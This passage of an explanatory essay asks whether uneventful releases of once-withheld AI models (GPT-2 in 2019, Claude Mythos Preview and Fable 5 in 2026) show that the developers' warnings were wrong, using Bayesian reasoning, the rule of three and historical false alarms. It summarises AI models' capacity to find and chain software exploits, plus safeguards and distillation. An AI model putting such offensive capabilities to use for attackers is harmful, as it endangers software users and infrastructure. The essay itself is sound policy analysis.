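# Whether an uneventful release after precautionary AI withholding shows the warning was wrong

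## What was withheld, what was released, and what "wrong" can mean

AI developers usually publish a model, or start selling access to it, soon after training it. Occasionally a developer withholds one, meaning that it decides not to make the model generally available because of the harm people might do with it. The developer may later release the model or a version of it. The release counts as uneventful if nobody then publicly traces serious harm of the predicted kind to the model. Critics conclude from an uneventful release that the warning was wrong. Whether that follows depends on what the developer warned of and on what "wrong" means.

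Most of the material comes from two cases. OpenAI, then a non-profit research lab in San Francisco, withheld a text generator called GPT-2 in 2019. Anthropic withheld a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, in 2026. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark signed OpenAI's 2019 announcement and later helped found Anthropic.

### GPT-2, February to November 2019

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word of a text and can therefore write new text. Its largest version has about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, whose count is a rough measure of a model's size. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages. In its announcement of 14 February 2019, *Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI estimated that the model produced a reasonable passage about half the time on familiar topics. It also made errors such as describing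 fires burning under water.

That day OpenAI published only the smallest version and withheld the training data, the training code and the larger models. In May it released the next size and named its method staged release, which means releasing a model in steps, by size or by group of users, with time between steps to watch for harm. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists the releases as 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Four outside research groups studied misuse, detection and bias in the meantime.

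During the nine months of OpenAI's staged release, students at Brown University built and published a model similar to GPT-2, partly to prove that they could. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also replicated GPT-2 but decided against publishing after talking to researchers. By November, other organisations had released larger language models, and OpenAI completed the last stage partly to give the field a full test case of staged release.

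### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5, April to June 2026

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that is unusually good at breaking software. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, and required them to use it only for security work.

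The company did not plan to make that particular model generally available. It said it aimed to release models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. On 28 May, Anthropic announced "swift progress" on those safeguards, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, it opened Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Fable 5 routes most requests in risky fields, such as hacking, to a weaker model. Only vetted users received access to Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted.

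In November 2019 the public got the same model that OpenAI had withheld in February. In June 2026 it got a model comparable in underlying strength to the one withheld in that case, but with its hacking skills restricted. Nobody has released the unrestricted model generally, so the effect of doing so is unknown.

### Open weights and hosted access

The releases also differ in whether the developer can undo them. A model's weights are, roughly, its parameters after training, stored as a file. OpenAI released GPT-2 as open weights, so anyone could download the file, run it on their own computer, copy it and train it further. The developer cannot recall such copies or see what people do with them. One of OpenAI's partners, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute, had further trained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

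Fable 5 is available through hosted access, which means the weights stay on servers run by Anthropic or its cloud partners, and users send requests and receive answers. Anthropic can therefore filter requests, keep 30 days of traffic for inspection, and switch the model off. At one point after the launch, it suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later restored it. However, a competitor can train its own model on a hosted model's answers, a practice called distillation, and Anthropic cannot switch off that copy. Fable 5's filters are also designed to catch distillation attempts.

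OpenAI could not take back a model once it had released the weights, which is a good reason to release larger models gradually. Anthropic hosted its model, so it could give more users access and later withdraw it. A mistaken release of open weights is therefore worse than an equally mistaken hosted release, and a developer may reasonably require less evidence of danger before delaying an open-weights release.

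### What the companies said would happen

OpenAI listed four malicious uses of systems like GPT-2: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, automated abuse or fakery on social media, and automated spam and phishing. Its overall concern was that such models would be used "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale." It had in mind "malicious actors," some of them political, who were already running fake accounts and teams of trolls. It did not say how likely this misuse was or when it might happen. It called the decision an experiment, admitted "we are not sure that it is the right decision today," and promised to discuss the matter again in six months. It conceded that others could reproduce the work, but the decision was partly meant to allow time for a discussion of what AI researchers should publish.

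Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, came closest to giving a deadline in interviews. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019), he said that the technology could serve disinformation or propaganda if it matured, and added "I'd give it one or two years." He was estimating when the technology would mature, and said only that it could then be used this way. In a milder remark that appears in The Week's *What makes OpenAI's text robot 'malicious'?*, he said OpenAI was "not sounding the alarm" yet, though two or three more years of progress might change that. These remarks place much of the danger in GPT-2's successors. OpenAI did not forecast that GPT-2 itself would wreck public debate within months, so judging the 2019 warning by whether that happened tests a claim OpenAI did not make.

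Anthropic was more definite about the harm. It wrote that, without safeguards, skills like those of Mythos Preview "could make cyberattacks of all kinds much more frequent and destructive." It named China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of existing state-sponsored attacks, and worried about the skills spreading beyond "actors who are committed to deploying them safely." It was vaguer about likelihood and timing, saying only that the fallout "could be severe" and that "it will not be long" before such capabilities spread. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the company had been most troubled by Mythos Preview's ability to turn the flaws it found into working attacks and chain those together from end to end.

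The warning contained two predictions. The first, made in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied Mythos Preview, was that making the model broadly available could speed up attacks. The second was that comparable skills would soon reach careless or hostile people through some developer's model, which could happen whatever Anthropic did with its own. Neither was a forecast of catastrophe. Anthropic concluded in the system card that "catastrophic risks remain low," referring to chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and runaway automation of research, and stated in a footnote that its formal safety policy had not required it to withhold the model.

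Most people remember both warnings as "too dangerous to release." The phrase does not occur in OpenAI's announcement, but it was in the newspapers within a day. Cockburn (2019), in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, attributed it to the developers, and WIRED ran a similar headline, *The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public*. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called such a headline "overwrought" and set OpenAI's actual wording beside it. Seven years later, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* still attributed the phrase to OpenAI. OpenAI shared some of the blame. It had briefed journalists under embargo, and the language researcher Matt Gardner complained, in a post that The Next Web reproduced, that no researchers he knew of had seen the large model and that OpenAI "intentionally blew it up."

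Much the same happened in 2026. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had called Mythos too dangerous for the general public, and Understanding AI ran a piece titled *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*. The phrase "too dangerous to release" appears in neither the Glasswing announcement nor the system card's account of the release decision. It is a fairer paraphrase of Anthropic's position than it was of OpenAI's, since Anthropic did say that its model posed a higher level of risk and that safeguards had to come first. But it leaves out the condition "without better safeguards", which makes a release nine weeks later sound like a change of mind when it is compatible with what Anthropic said.

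Neither company gave the details needed to judge its warning: how much harm would confirm it, how probable that harm was, and by what date a lack of harm would count against it. Anthropic came closest to giving a baseline when it estimated that cybercrime costs the world around $500 billion a year, but it did not predict how much that figure would rise.

### Four ways for a warning to be wrong

People who argue about these cases often misunderstand each other because they are judging from different moments. An ex ante judgment considers what was known when the decision was made, while an ex post judgment considers what happened afterwards. In 2025 Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead and a co-author of the GPT-2 announcement, granted that releasing the model immediately would probably have been fine ex post. He denied that this made immediate release a responsible choice ex ante, given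 what OpenAI knew. He was replying to a newer OpenAI document that, as he read it, treated the old caution as unnecessary (Brundage quoted in Fortune, 2025).

In the plainest sense, a warning is wrong if the event it forecast did not occur. An uneventful release seems to show that a warning was wrong by this ex post test. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The test is harder to apply to Mythos, because the event Anthropic feared depended on a release without safeguards, and that release never took place.

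A warning can also be wrong because its probability was too high for the evidence at the time. Since neither company stated a probability, critics have had to respond to the one they inferred. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, was less worried than OpenAI in 2019 because people can easily write fake news without a machine. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described a largely negative reaction among academic language researchers, some of whom thought the model was nothing special. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that Mythos Preview was only incrementally better than other recent models. Outside testing gives his claim limited support. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's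 cyber capabilities* that the model was a step up over earlier models, with significant gains on simulated multi-step attacks, although the field was already improving fast. These tests are good evidence of what the model could do, but they do not measure how often criminals would have used it or how successfully.

The third complaint is that withholding did more harm than it could be expected to prevent. This is also an ex ante judgement, because it weighs expected harms, and it can go against a developer whose probability estimate was sensible. In 2019 withholding mainly hindered researchers, who were building new systems on published language models, and the AI magazine The Gradient printed an open letter, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, asking for the release. In 2026 it affected everyone who wanted the stronger model for harmless work and had to wait nine weeks. The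 developer Simon Willison, who was among those waiting, thought the extra time for defenders was "a reasonable trade-off."

Finally, withholding may have made no difference. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staging GPT-2's release had not been particularly useful because others could so easily replicate the work, as the Brown students had done. Marcus similarly says that models with open weights could already do a fair amount of what Mythos Preview did. Defenders did at least have work to do during the nine weeks, since Understanding AI reported that 99 per cent of the bugs the model had found were still unpatched at the time of the announcement. But showing that the delay changed the outcome would require knowing what attackers would have done with the model in those weeks, and nobody observed that.

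A warning can be wrong in one of these senses and right in another. Suppose a developer estimates a one in ten chance of serious misuse, and the evidence supports exactly that estimate. Nine times out of ten, no serious misuse will occur, but the estimate will still have been right.

A warning can also be right even if withholding does no good. If a spammer had flooded the web in 2019 with text from the Brown students' copy, OpenAI's prediction would have come true even though it had withheld its own model. Withholding can also be justified when the warning exaggerates the probability of harm. Understanding AI suspected that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve Mythos Preview widely in April anyway. If so, the public lost little by waiting, and even a modest chance of preventing serious attacks could have justified the delay.

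## The case that a quiet release counts against the warning

Gary Marcus made the case sarcastically in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, when Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale in June 2026. He reminded readers that he had told them in April not to panic, and observed that two months later "the world has not ended." He added that a model supposedly too dangerous to release was now available to anyone who could pay, with some guardrails. He also pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the alarm, and that the general release came just as companies were starting to limit their AI spending.

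Marcus accuses the three Anthropic founders who had signed OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement of repeating the same "scare, hype, release" routine for seven years. In effect, he charges Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and his colleagues with crying wolf. On this view, they have raised the alarm twice, the harm they warned of has not come, and people should ignore a third warning.

Amodei regards the same delay as a point in his favour. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that in October he cited holding Mythos back for four months when he defended Anthropic's "race to the top", its strategy of competing at the frontier while trying to pull rivals towards higher safety standards. (Only nine weeks separated the announcement from Fable 5, so he presumably starts counting earlier.)

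Marcus infers from the lack of disaster that the danger was small, and from Anthropic's commercial interest that its warning was never worth much. The lack of disaster is evidence about the model that accumulates with time, whereas critics could, on the day of the announcement, already cite the commercial interest as a reason to distrust the company.

### What a quiet year does to a probability

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much the lack of disaster should lower someone's estimate of the danger. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a newly released model is dangerous. Suppose also that a dangerous model has a 40% chance of causing a visible incident within a year, while a harmless one has a 2% chance of being wrongly blamed for one by investigators. After a year without an incident, the observer should lower the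 30% estimate to about 21%.

Now imagine 1,000 such models, of which 300 are dangerous and 700 harmless. After a year, 180 of the dangerous ones and 686 of the harmless ones have caused no visible incident. That makes 866 quiet models, and 180 of them, or 21%, are dangerous. In symbols, with D for "dangerous" and Q for "a quiet year":

P(D | Q) = (0.60 × 0.30) / (0.60 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.70) ≈ 0.21

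So the observer should become less worried, as Marcus says, but only by nine percentage points. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of a quiet year if the model is dangerous divided by the probability if it is harmless, or 0.60 / 0.98, about 0.61. A ratio of 1 would mean the quiet year carried no information, and a ratio near 0 would make it almost certain that the model is harmless.

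The result depends heavily on how likely a dangerous model is to cause a visible incident. If that probability is 90%, only 30 of the 300 dangerous models cause none, and a quiet release lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 30% to about 4%. At the original 40%, it would take five years in a row without a visible incident to get that low, assuming the risk stayed the same each year.

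Most of the disagreement about quiet releases should therefore be about how likely a dangerous model is to do harm that somebody notices and publicly traces to it. If such a model does serious harm 80% of the time and investigators trace half of that harm, the probability is the 40% in the example. If they trace only a tenth, it drops to 8%, and a quiet year lowers the observer's estimate only from 30% to 29%.

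In 2019 OpenAI feared deceptive and abusive text. Readers can seldom tell whether a program wrote a fake review or a trollish comment, or which program did, so a quiet year is weak evidence against that kind of warning. The most sensational fears about Mythos are easier to check, because people notice when the power goes out, even if they don't learn which model the attackers used. The columnist Thomas Friedman wrote in the New York Times that if the tool became widely available, every criminal and terrorist could hack any major infrastructure system. But his prediction depended on that wide availability, and the version that became widely available in June had restricted hacking skills.

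When Marcus wrote that the world had not ended, general access was only just beginning, and for the two months before that only Anthropic's chosen partners had access. Under those conditions even a very dangerous model would probably have caused no public disaster, so the likelihood ratio for those two months is close to 1. The months after June are a better test, though a short one. On the numbers above, half a year without an incident lowers the 30% probability to about 25%.

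### Distrusting the company

The commercial argument concerns how likely the warning was to be correct before the release provided any evidence. That depends partly on how often the developer would call a harmless model dangerous.

Suppose that before any announcement a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that the developer would warn about 90% of dangerous models. An observer who trusts the developer assumes it would also warn about 5% of harmless models, so a warning should raise that observer's estimate of the danger to 67%. A suspicious observer assumes the developer benefits so much from publicity that it would warn about 30% of harmless models, so the warning raises the estimate only to 25%. On the earlier figures, a quiet year then lowers the trusting observer's estimate to 55% and the suspicious observer's to 17%. They still disagree sharply, almost entirely because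 of what they thought of the developer beforehand.

The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport is an example of the suspicious observer. Within about a week of the announcement, he concluded in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that people should "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until someone has independently verified them. He relied on outside evidence that the model's skills were less new than they sounded, since there had not yet been an uneventful release to cite. The security expert Stanislav Fort had tried eight existing cheap models on a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had advertised, and all eight found it. The head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had reported that small models recovered much of Mythos Preview's analysis.

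A reader replied under the article that these were the same experiment, which the Hugging Face chief was only quoting. More seriously, Fort's company, Aisle, had given the small models the faulty function, often with hints about what to look for. Aisle acknowledged that the results were an upper limit on how the models would do searching a whole codebase unaided. Searching is much of the work, since a large program contains thousands of functions, most of them sound. Fort's experiment is decent evidence that cheap models can recognise a flaw when given the code that contains it, but it does little to show that they could have replaced Mythos Preview.

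Marcus had a better objection in April. Anthropic's researchers had tested the model on an easier job than a real attacker would face, with "sandboxing" turned off. Sandboxing confines a program so that someone who breaks into it cannot reach the rest of the computer. This was a reason to think the demonstration overstated the immediate threat, and it was available on the day. But Marcus also took the demonstration as proof that regulation and technical defences needed work. His April forecast was that there was no need to panic yet. A quiet summer fits that forecast well, but it fits many forecasts that were more worried nearly as well.

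### From one release to many

If one forecaster thinks each release of a powerful model carries a 5% chance of a serious public incident, such as a serious cyberattack, and another thinks the chance is 0.1%, they would probably disagree about withholding. A 5% chance is a good reason to wait a few weeks, but a 0.1% chance may not be.

If a worried forecaster gave a quiet release a 95% chance and a relaxed one gave it 99.9%, a single quiet release favours the relaxed forecaster by a factor of only about 1.05. Anyone who says this refutes the worried forecaster is mistaking her 5% chance of trouble for a prediction that trouble would happen.

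A long series of quiet releases is much stronger evidence than a single one. The probability of sixty in a row is 0.95^60, or 4.6%, if the worried forecaster is right, and 94% if the relaxed one is. Such a series therefore favours the relaxed forecaster by about 20 to 1. So people who complain of repeated false alarms are right in principle, provided the series is long enough and the releases are independent.

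One incident would undo this. If fifty-nine of the sixty releases were quiet and one was not, the evidence would favor the worried forecaster by about 2.6 to 1, because the incident was fifty times more probable on her view.

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. If no event occurs in n independent trials, the data are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate as high as about 3/n. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) explained the rule to doctors who had tried a treatment on a small number of patients and seen no bad reactions.

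The 3 comes from calculating how high the rate p could be before n quiet trials would be surprising, meaning they had less than a 5% chance of happening. The chance of n quiet trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n.

| Quiet releases in a row | Highest incident rate still compatible with them (exact) | Rule of three |
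|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | no use |
| 2 | 78% | no use |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

GPT-2 and the Mythos-class models are two cases of release after precautionary withholding. Even if both releases were quiet and were fair tests of the warnings, they could not exclude an incident rate of three in four such releases. Nobody believes the rate is that high, but for reasons other than these two releases.

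### Whether AI releases belong in one pool

Developers have released far more than sixty language models, so a critic might reasonably ask to count them all. But the arithmetic for sixty releases assumes that each is a separate draw from the same distribution, as with sixty patients who take the same pill.

AI releases are not very independent of one another. Companies build new versions on old ones, copy each other's safeguards and face the same attackers. Suppose the sixty releases consist of ten families of six near-identical versions, and the versions in each family turn out safe or unsafe together. Then there are only ten independent trials, and the highest incident rate compatible with the record rises from about 5% to 26%.

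The releases also aren't very similar. Developers publish stronger models each year, and the quiet release of a weak model is little evidence about a strong one. Newport would reply that Mythos Preview belonged to a gradual trend. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found more than 500 unknown flaws that an attacker could use. On a well-known cybersecurity test, Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% and Mythos Preview 83.1%, which Newport calls solid incremental progress. If he is right, the quiet releases of earlier models are some evidence about the new one.

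But Newport also cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 successfully attacked 87% of the known vulnerabilities that researchers gave it, while GPT-3.5, the generation before, managed close to none. The record of models up to GPT-3.5 would have been a long series of failures, and it would not have predicted GPT-4's success. A sixteen-point gain on a test could also mislead in either direction, because an attack often needs several steps to succeed in sequence. If a model completes each of ten steps with probability 0.67, it completes the whole chain about 2% of the time. At 0.83, that rises to about 16%. These figures are not measurements of Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview, but they show how a moderate improvement at each step can greatly increase the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

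Pooling releases is most defensible when they are similar in capability, safeguards and kind of access. That leaves too few releases to rule out the risks of a few per cent that the two forecasters disagree about.

### The scanner that was going to wreck the internet

Critics of AI caution can also cite older false alarms. Their closest parallel to Mythos is SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, a free program that scanned a network and listed its known security holes. Its makers, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema, put it on the internet on 5 April 1995, and people downloaded more than 10,000 copies within weeks.

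On the eve of the release, Brown (1995) wrote in *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet*, an article in The Independent, that the program would "put enormous power into the hands of malicious hackers." The security veteran Donn Parker went further. He compared the release to handing out rocket launchers and expected to see the internet "completely wrecked." Farmer lost his job at Silicon Graphics. The internet was still working two weeks after the release.

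Louis Anslow retold this story in June 2026 for the newsletter *Pessimists Archive* and compared it with the alarm over Mythos. He noted that any network administrator could use SATAN to find the holes in their own system, whereas Anthropic was keeping Mythos for a chosen few. Farmer had mocked the idea that some tools are "magic swords" fit only for "the computer gods", and Anslow used those words against Anthropic. His history therefore supports the claims that the alarm of 1995 was exaggerated and that restricting such a tool deprives defenders of it.

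In *Before Mythos There Was SATAN*, the pattern-recognition researcher Andreas Maier (2026) agrees that the rhetoric about the two tools is the same, and that a tool for finding weaknesses helps the people who patch them if they can get it. But he rejects much of the comparison because SATAN only looked for holes that somebody had already catalogued, while Mythos can read unfamiliar code, find unknown holes and write working attacks on them. Sources from the time support his description of SATAN. Brown noted in his alarming article that all the flaws on SATAN's list had been published before Farmer wrote the program, although they were hard to find and collate. Farmer and Venema had made known attacks more convenient without adding new ones, so the calm after SATAN's release is a poor guide to what would follow the release of a tool that makes new attacks possible.

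Maier also argues that attackers already have such tools. He cites Anthropic's own report on misuse, which described attackers using AI to rebuild malware as soon as security software flagged it. It also described intrusions that went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a cloud system in about three hours. The fact that attackers have these tools makes the danger more believable than it was in 1995, but it also weakens the case for withholding any single model. Maier observes that defenders now use the point to argue that they need the strongest model, while Anthropic uses it to argue that access must be restricted.

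The last difference he lists is that Anthropic can switch off access to Mythos, while Farmer could not do the same for SATAN once people had downloaded it. In this respect, SATAN is more like GPT-2 than like Mythos.

The argument from a quiet release is at least as old as SATAN. Two days after the program came out, Christopher Klaus posted *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE* (1995) to Bugtraq, a mailing list for security specialists. "Looks like we survived," he wrote, and he called the whole affair a "mega hype negative story." With the figures from the earlier example, two days without an incident would lower a 30% probability of danger to 29.9%. They are stronger evidence against someone like Parker, who seemed to expect a disaster almost immediately.

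Klaus did offer reasons unrelated to the two days. SATAN needed 32 megabytes of memory, a great deal at the time, along with other software that he thought most hackers could not manage. He also asked whether CERT, the team that collected reports of security incidents, had seen a dramatic increase in break-ins, which was the right question. But he was hardly neutral. He had written a rival scanner, and in the same message he announced a new version that he said performed many more checks than SATAN. If so, hackers had another free tool, which limited how much SATAN could add to the danger.

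Bicknell (1995) replied to Klaus within hours. He agreed that the alarm was hype but disagreed with nearly all of Klaus's reasons. He pointed out that computer science undergraduates at his university had accounts on a machine with more than 600 megabytes and the extra software already installed. He was optimistic because he expected administrators to fix the holes on almost every machine within a week, but he worried that people might add new modules to SATAN later.

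Bicknell was too optimistic about the patching. According to Maier, Farmer used SATAN for an audit in 1996 and found thousands of unpatched sites. Hackers defaced the CIA's website the same year, though Maier does not connect this with SATAN. The internet survived even though a great many administrators had not prepared, which suggests that Parker had overestimated the danger and that hurried patching was not what prevented a disaster. Its survival does not contradict Farmer's more modest prediction that the release would cause "some serious damage to some people" but still do more good than harm.

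### Choosing which false alarms to count

In 2024 a version of the same argument circulated online, using coffee instead of SATAN. People argued that AI will be safe because coffee was once thought dangerous and turned out to be safe. In that form the argument is plainly invalid. Coffee and AI have nothing in common except that people worried about them, so the safety of one does not show that the other is safe.

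A more generous reading is that the coffee story illustrates a general pattern. If most warnings about new technology have been false, a new warning deserves a low starting probability. That is a respectable argument, but it requires a fair sample of warnings, and people who collect funny old newspaper clippings do not take one. If ten out of every hundred warnings proved correct, a collector who looked only for failures would find ninety and miss the ten. Someone else could fill a book with dangers that people took too lightly, such as asbestos and leaded petrol, but neither collection would show what proportion of warnings prove correct.

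The communication scholar Sean Lawson has a better comparison class, since he stays within one field and one kind of predicted disaster. In *The Day After 2* (2026), he argues that AI executives are repeating a script from thirty years of American cybersecurity debates, in which catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and only the aftermath will move Washington to act. Journalists then treat the scenario as evidence of the threat because serious people are worried about it.

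If Lawson is right that thirty years have passed without a cyberattack on the predicted scale, and each year counts as one trial, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 10% on the yearly probability of such an attack. That is well below the estimate of anyone who thought catastrophe more likely than not in any given year, but it still allows a yearly risk that most governments would consider alarming. The calculation also assumes that attackers in 2026 have roughly the same abilities as attackers in 1996, which people worried about Mythos reject.

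One of the predictions Lawson criticises has a date. He cites an October 2026 Axios report that AI companies were rehearsing for a major catastrophe, which they expected within six to twelve months. It would most likely be a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, power or water, so hardly anyone could overlook it. If it hasn't happened by October 2027, that will count much more against a forecaster who gave it an 80% chance than against one who gave it 10%.

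### Whether false alarms cost trust

In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, nobody believes the boy when the wolf finally comes because his earlier alarms were false. A reasonable warning could also lead people to ignore later ones if they judge it by its result. The best evidence on whether this happens comes from American tornado warnings, about three quarters of which are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 across parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a typical amount of variation between places, they estimated that a tornado would kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more. The effect is large, and the study measured deaths and injuries, whereas most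 research on the subject relies on what people say they would do.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and found that the actual false-alarm ratio for tornado warnings in a person's county did not predict whether that person took protective action. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and those who believed false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, also found that people's impressions of the ratio were only weakly related to the actual ratio, but they found less protective action in counties where the actual ratio was higher.

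The studies measure different things, which may account for some of the conflict. Survey respondents can misremember or flatter themselves, and in a comparison between regions, the effect of some other local difference, such as housing quality, can look like an effect of false alarms. Together, the studies make some loss of trust plausible but not inevitable. Forecasters cannot avoid the problem simply by warning less often, because a higher threshold for warnings generally means missing more tornadoes.

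AI companies probably have less public trust than weather forecasters. Forecasters don't sell a product that becomes more desirable when people hear how powerful it is, and residents know what to do when they hear a tornado warning. Newport's advice shows that some listeners had stopped believing AI companies' warnings even before Fable 5 came out, because of the companies' incentives and what he saw as a history of exaggeration.

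False alarms can also do harm when people believe them. Lawson (2026), in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, argues that predictions of technological doom in the late 1990s helped distract the United States from the growing threat of Islamist terrorism, and that officials are now making the same mistake with AI. On this view, a warning does some harm as soon as officials act on it, whether or not anyone loses trust. Measuring that harm would require knowing what officials in the 1990s would otherwise have done with the attention they gave to computers, which is as hard to establish as what criminals would have done with Mythos Preview in April.

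## The case for judging the decision by what was known at the time

In March 2025 OpenAI seemed to side with critics of its caution over GPT-2. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company wrote that it had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, to arrive in a single jump. It now expected AGI to be one point in a long series of increasingly useful systems. Someone who expects a jump can only practise for it, OpenAI wrote, by treating today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power." It gave its handling of GPT-2 as the example. Its new principle was iterative deployment, which means releasing each system, learning from how people use it, and applying the lessons to the next one.

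Miles Brundage objected within days that immediate release could have turned out fine and still been an irresponsible decision at the time. In posts that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in the newsletter *AI 106 not so fast* (2025), Brundage asked what evidence showed that the caution had been "disproportionate" given what OpenAI knew in 2019.

OpenAI has since removed the word "disproportionate" from its document. In an earlier version, which Mowshowitz quoted in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025), OpenAI wrote of "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power" and said that it "didn't release the model." In the later version, OpenAI calls the caution "outsized" and says it "initially didn't release" GPT-2. The new wording was in place by 7 March, when Nolan (2025) quoted it in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*.

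Adding "initially" corrects a mistake, since OpenAI published the smallest GPT-2 on the first day and the largest nine months later. The switch to "outsized" matters less, because both words suggest that the caution was greater than the model warranted. OpenAI also now presents the caution as a source of "safety lessons". But neither version includes evidence that misuse looked too unlikely in February 2019 to justify waiting.

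Brundage also denied that anyone had withheld GPT-2 because they expected AGI to arrive suddenly. The 2019 announcement supports him. OpenAI's stated worries were spam, impersonation and fake news, which a modest text generator could produce even if progress were gradual. OpenAI did treat the decision partly as an experiment in how to publish AI research, but such experiments are useful whether progress is sudden or gradual. Brundage argued that the staged release, with lessons shared at each step, had been an early example of the iterative deployment that OpenAI was now recommending.

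His larger worry was that OpenAI was moving towards a burden of proof under which people would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" to slow a release down. That is a harsh reading of the whole document, most of which he praised, because OpenAI also wrote that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise and that it might limit some future models to trusted users. It is a fairer reading of the GPT-2 passage, where OpenAI treats past caution as excessive without examining what it knew at the time.

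Commercial motives can distort this kind of judgement too, because a company can profit from exaggerating a new model's danger or from deciding that its old worries were exaggerated. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* pointed out that learning from released products suits OpenAI's business. Gary Marcus, who later mocked Anthropic for withholding Mythos, told Nolan that the document was "an excuse to dump stuff in the real world" without proper testing. He evidently does not think companies should release everything at once.

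Mowshowitz agreed with Brundage that nobody had shown OpenAI to be mistaken given the information available. The worries about GPT-2 "look silly now, but that's hindsight," he wrote. He also credited OpenAI with testing the model while it could still turn it off. That is wrong, because OpenAI could not recall any version whose weights it had published, though between stages it could still decide not to publish the next size.

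### The best outcome and the right choice

In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson published a case in which the choice that would turn out best is not the one the person ought to make. A doctor called Jill has a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C would cure the patient completely and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot find out which is which.

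Jill should prescribe drug A, although she knows that one of the other two would be better for the patient. If he later learns that drug B would have cured him, he still cannot reasonably complain that Jill should have prescribed it. Jackson's explanation is that a fact can guide people's actions only if it is in some way available to them, and Jill had no way of knowing which drug was the cure.

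Staged release resembles drug A. The developer would have done best to release a harmless model immediately and never to release a sufficiently dangerous one. Someone looking back can therefore nearly always name a better option than releasing the model in steps, and this was predictable from the first day. Brundage can consistently concede that immediate release would have gone well and still defend the decision to wait.

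Some philosophers would reply that "ought" also has an objective sense, in which Jill ought to have given the patient whichever drug would cure him. A critic could say in the same sense that OpenAI ought to have published everything in February 2019. But the critic would be describing how things turned out, and OpenAI could agree without admitting to bad judgement.

Jackson's case is also deliberately easy to judge. Jill would be taking a large chance of killing her patient to clear up his skin, and nobody disputes the facts about the drugs. With GPT-2, people disagreed about how likely harm was, and waiting disadvantaged researchers who wanted the model. Anyone defending withholding has to explain how likely the harm must be to justify that disadvantage.

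### How likely the harm has to be

Meteorologists use a simple calculation to decide when a precaution is worth its cost, such as when a fruit grower should pay to protect an orchard against frost. The same calculation works for withholding a model. Let p be the probability that immediate release would lead to serious harm, and L the size of the loss if it did. Let C be the cost of delay, which the developer and would-be users bear whether or not the model is dangerous. Let r be the share of the loss that delay would prevent. If attackers could do half the damage anyway with other tools, r is 0.5.

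Immediate release has an expected loss of pL. Delay costs C for certain, plus whatever part of the loss it fails to prevent, so its expected cost is C + p(1 − r)L. Withholding is better when

C + p(1 − r)L < pL

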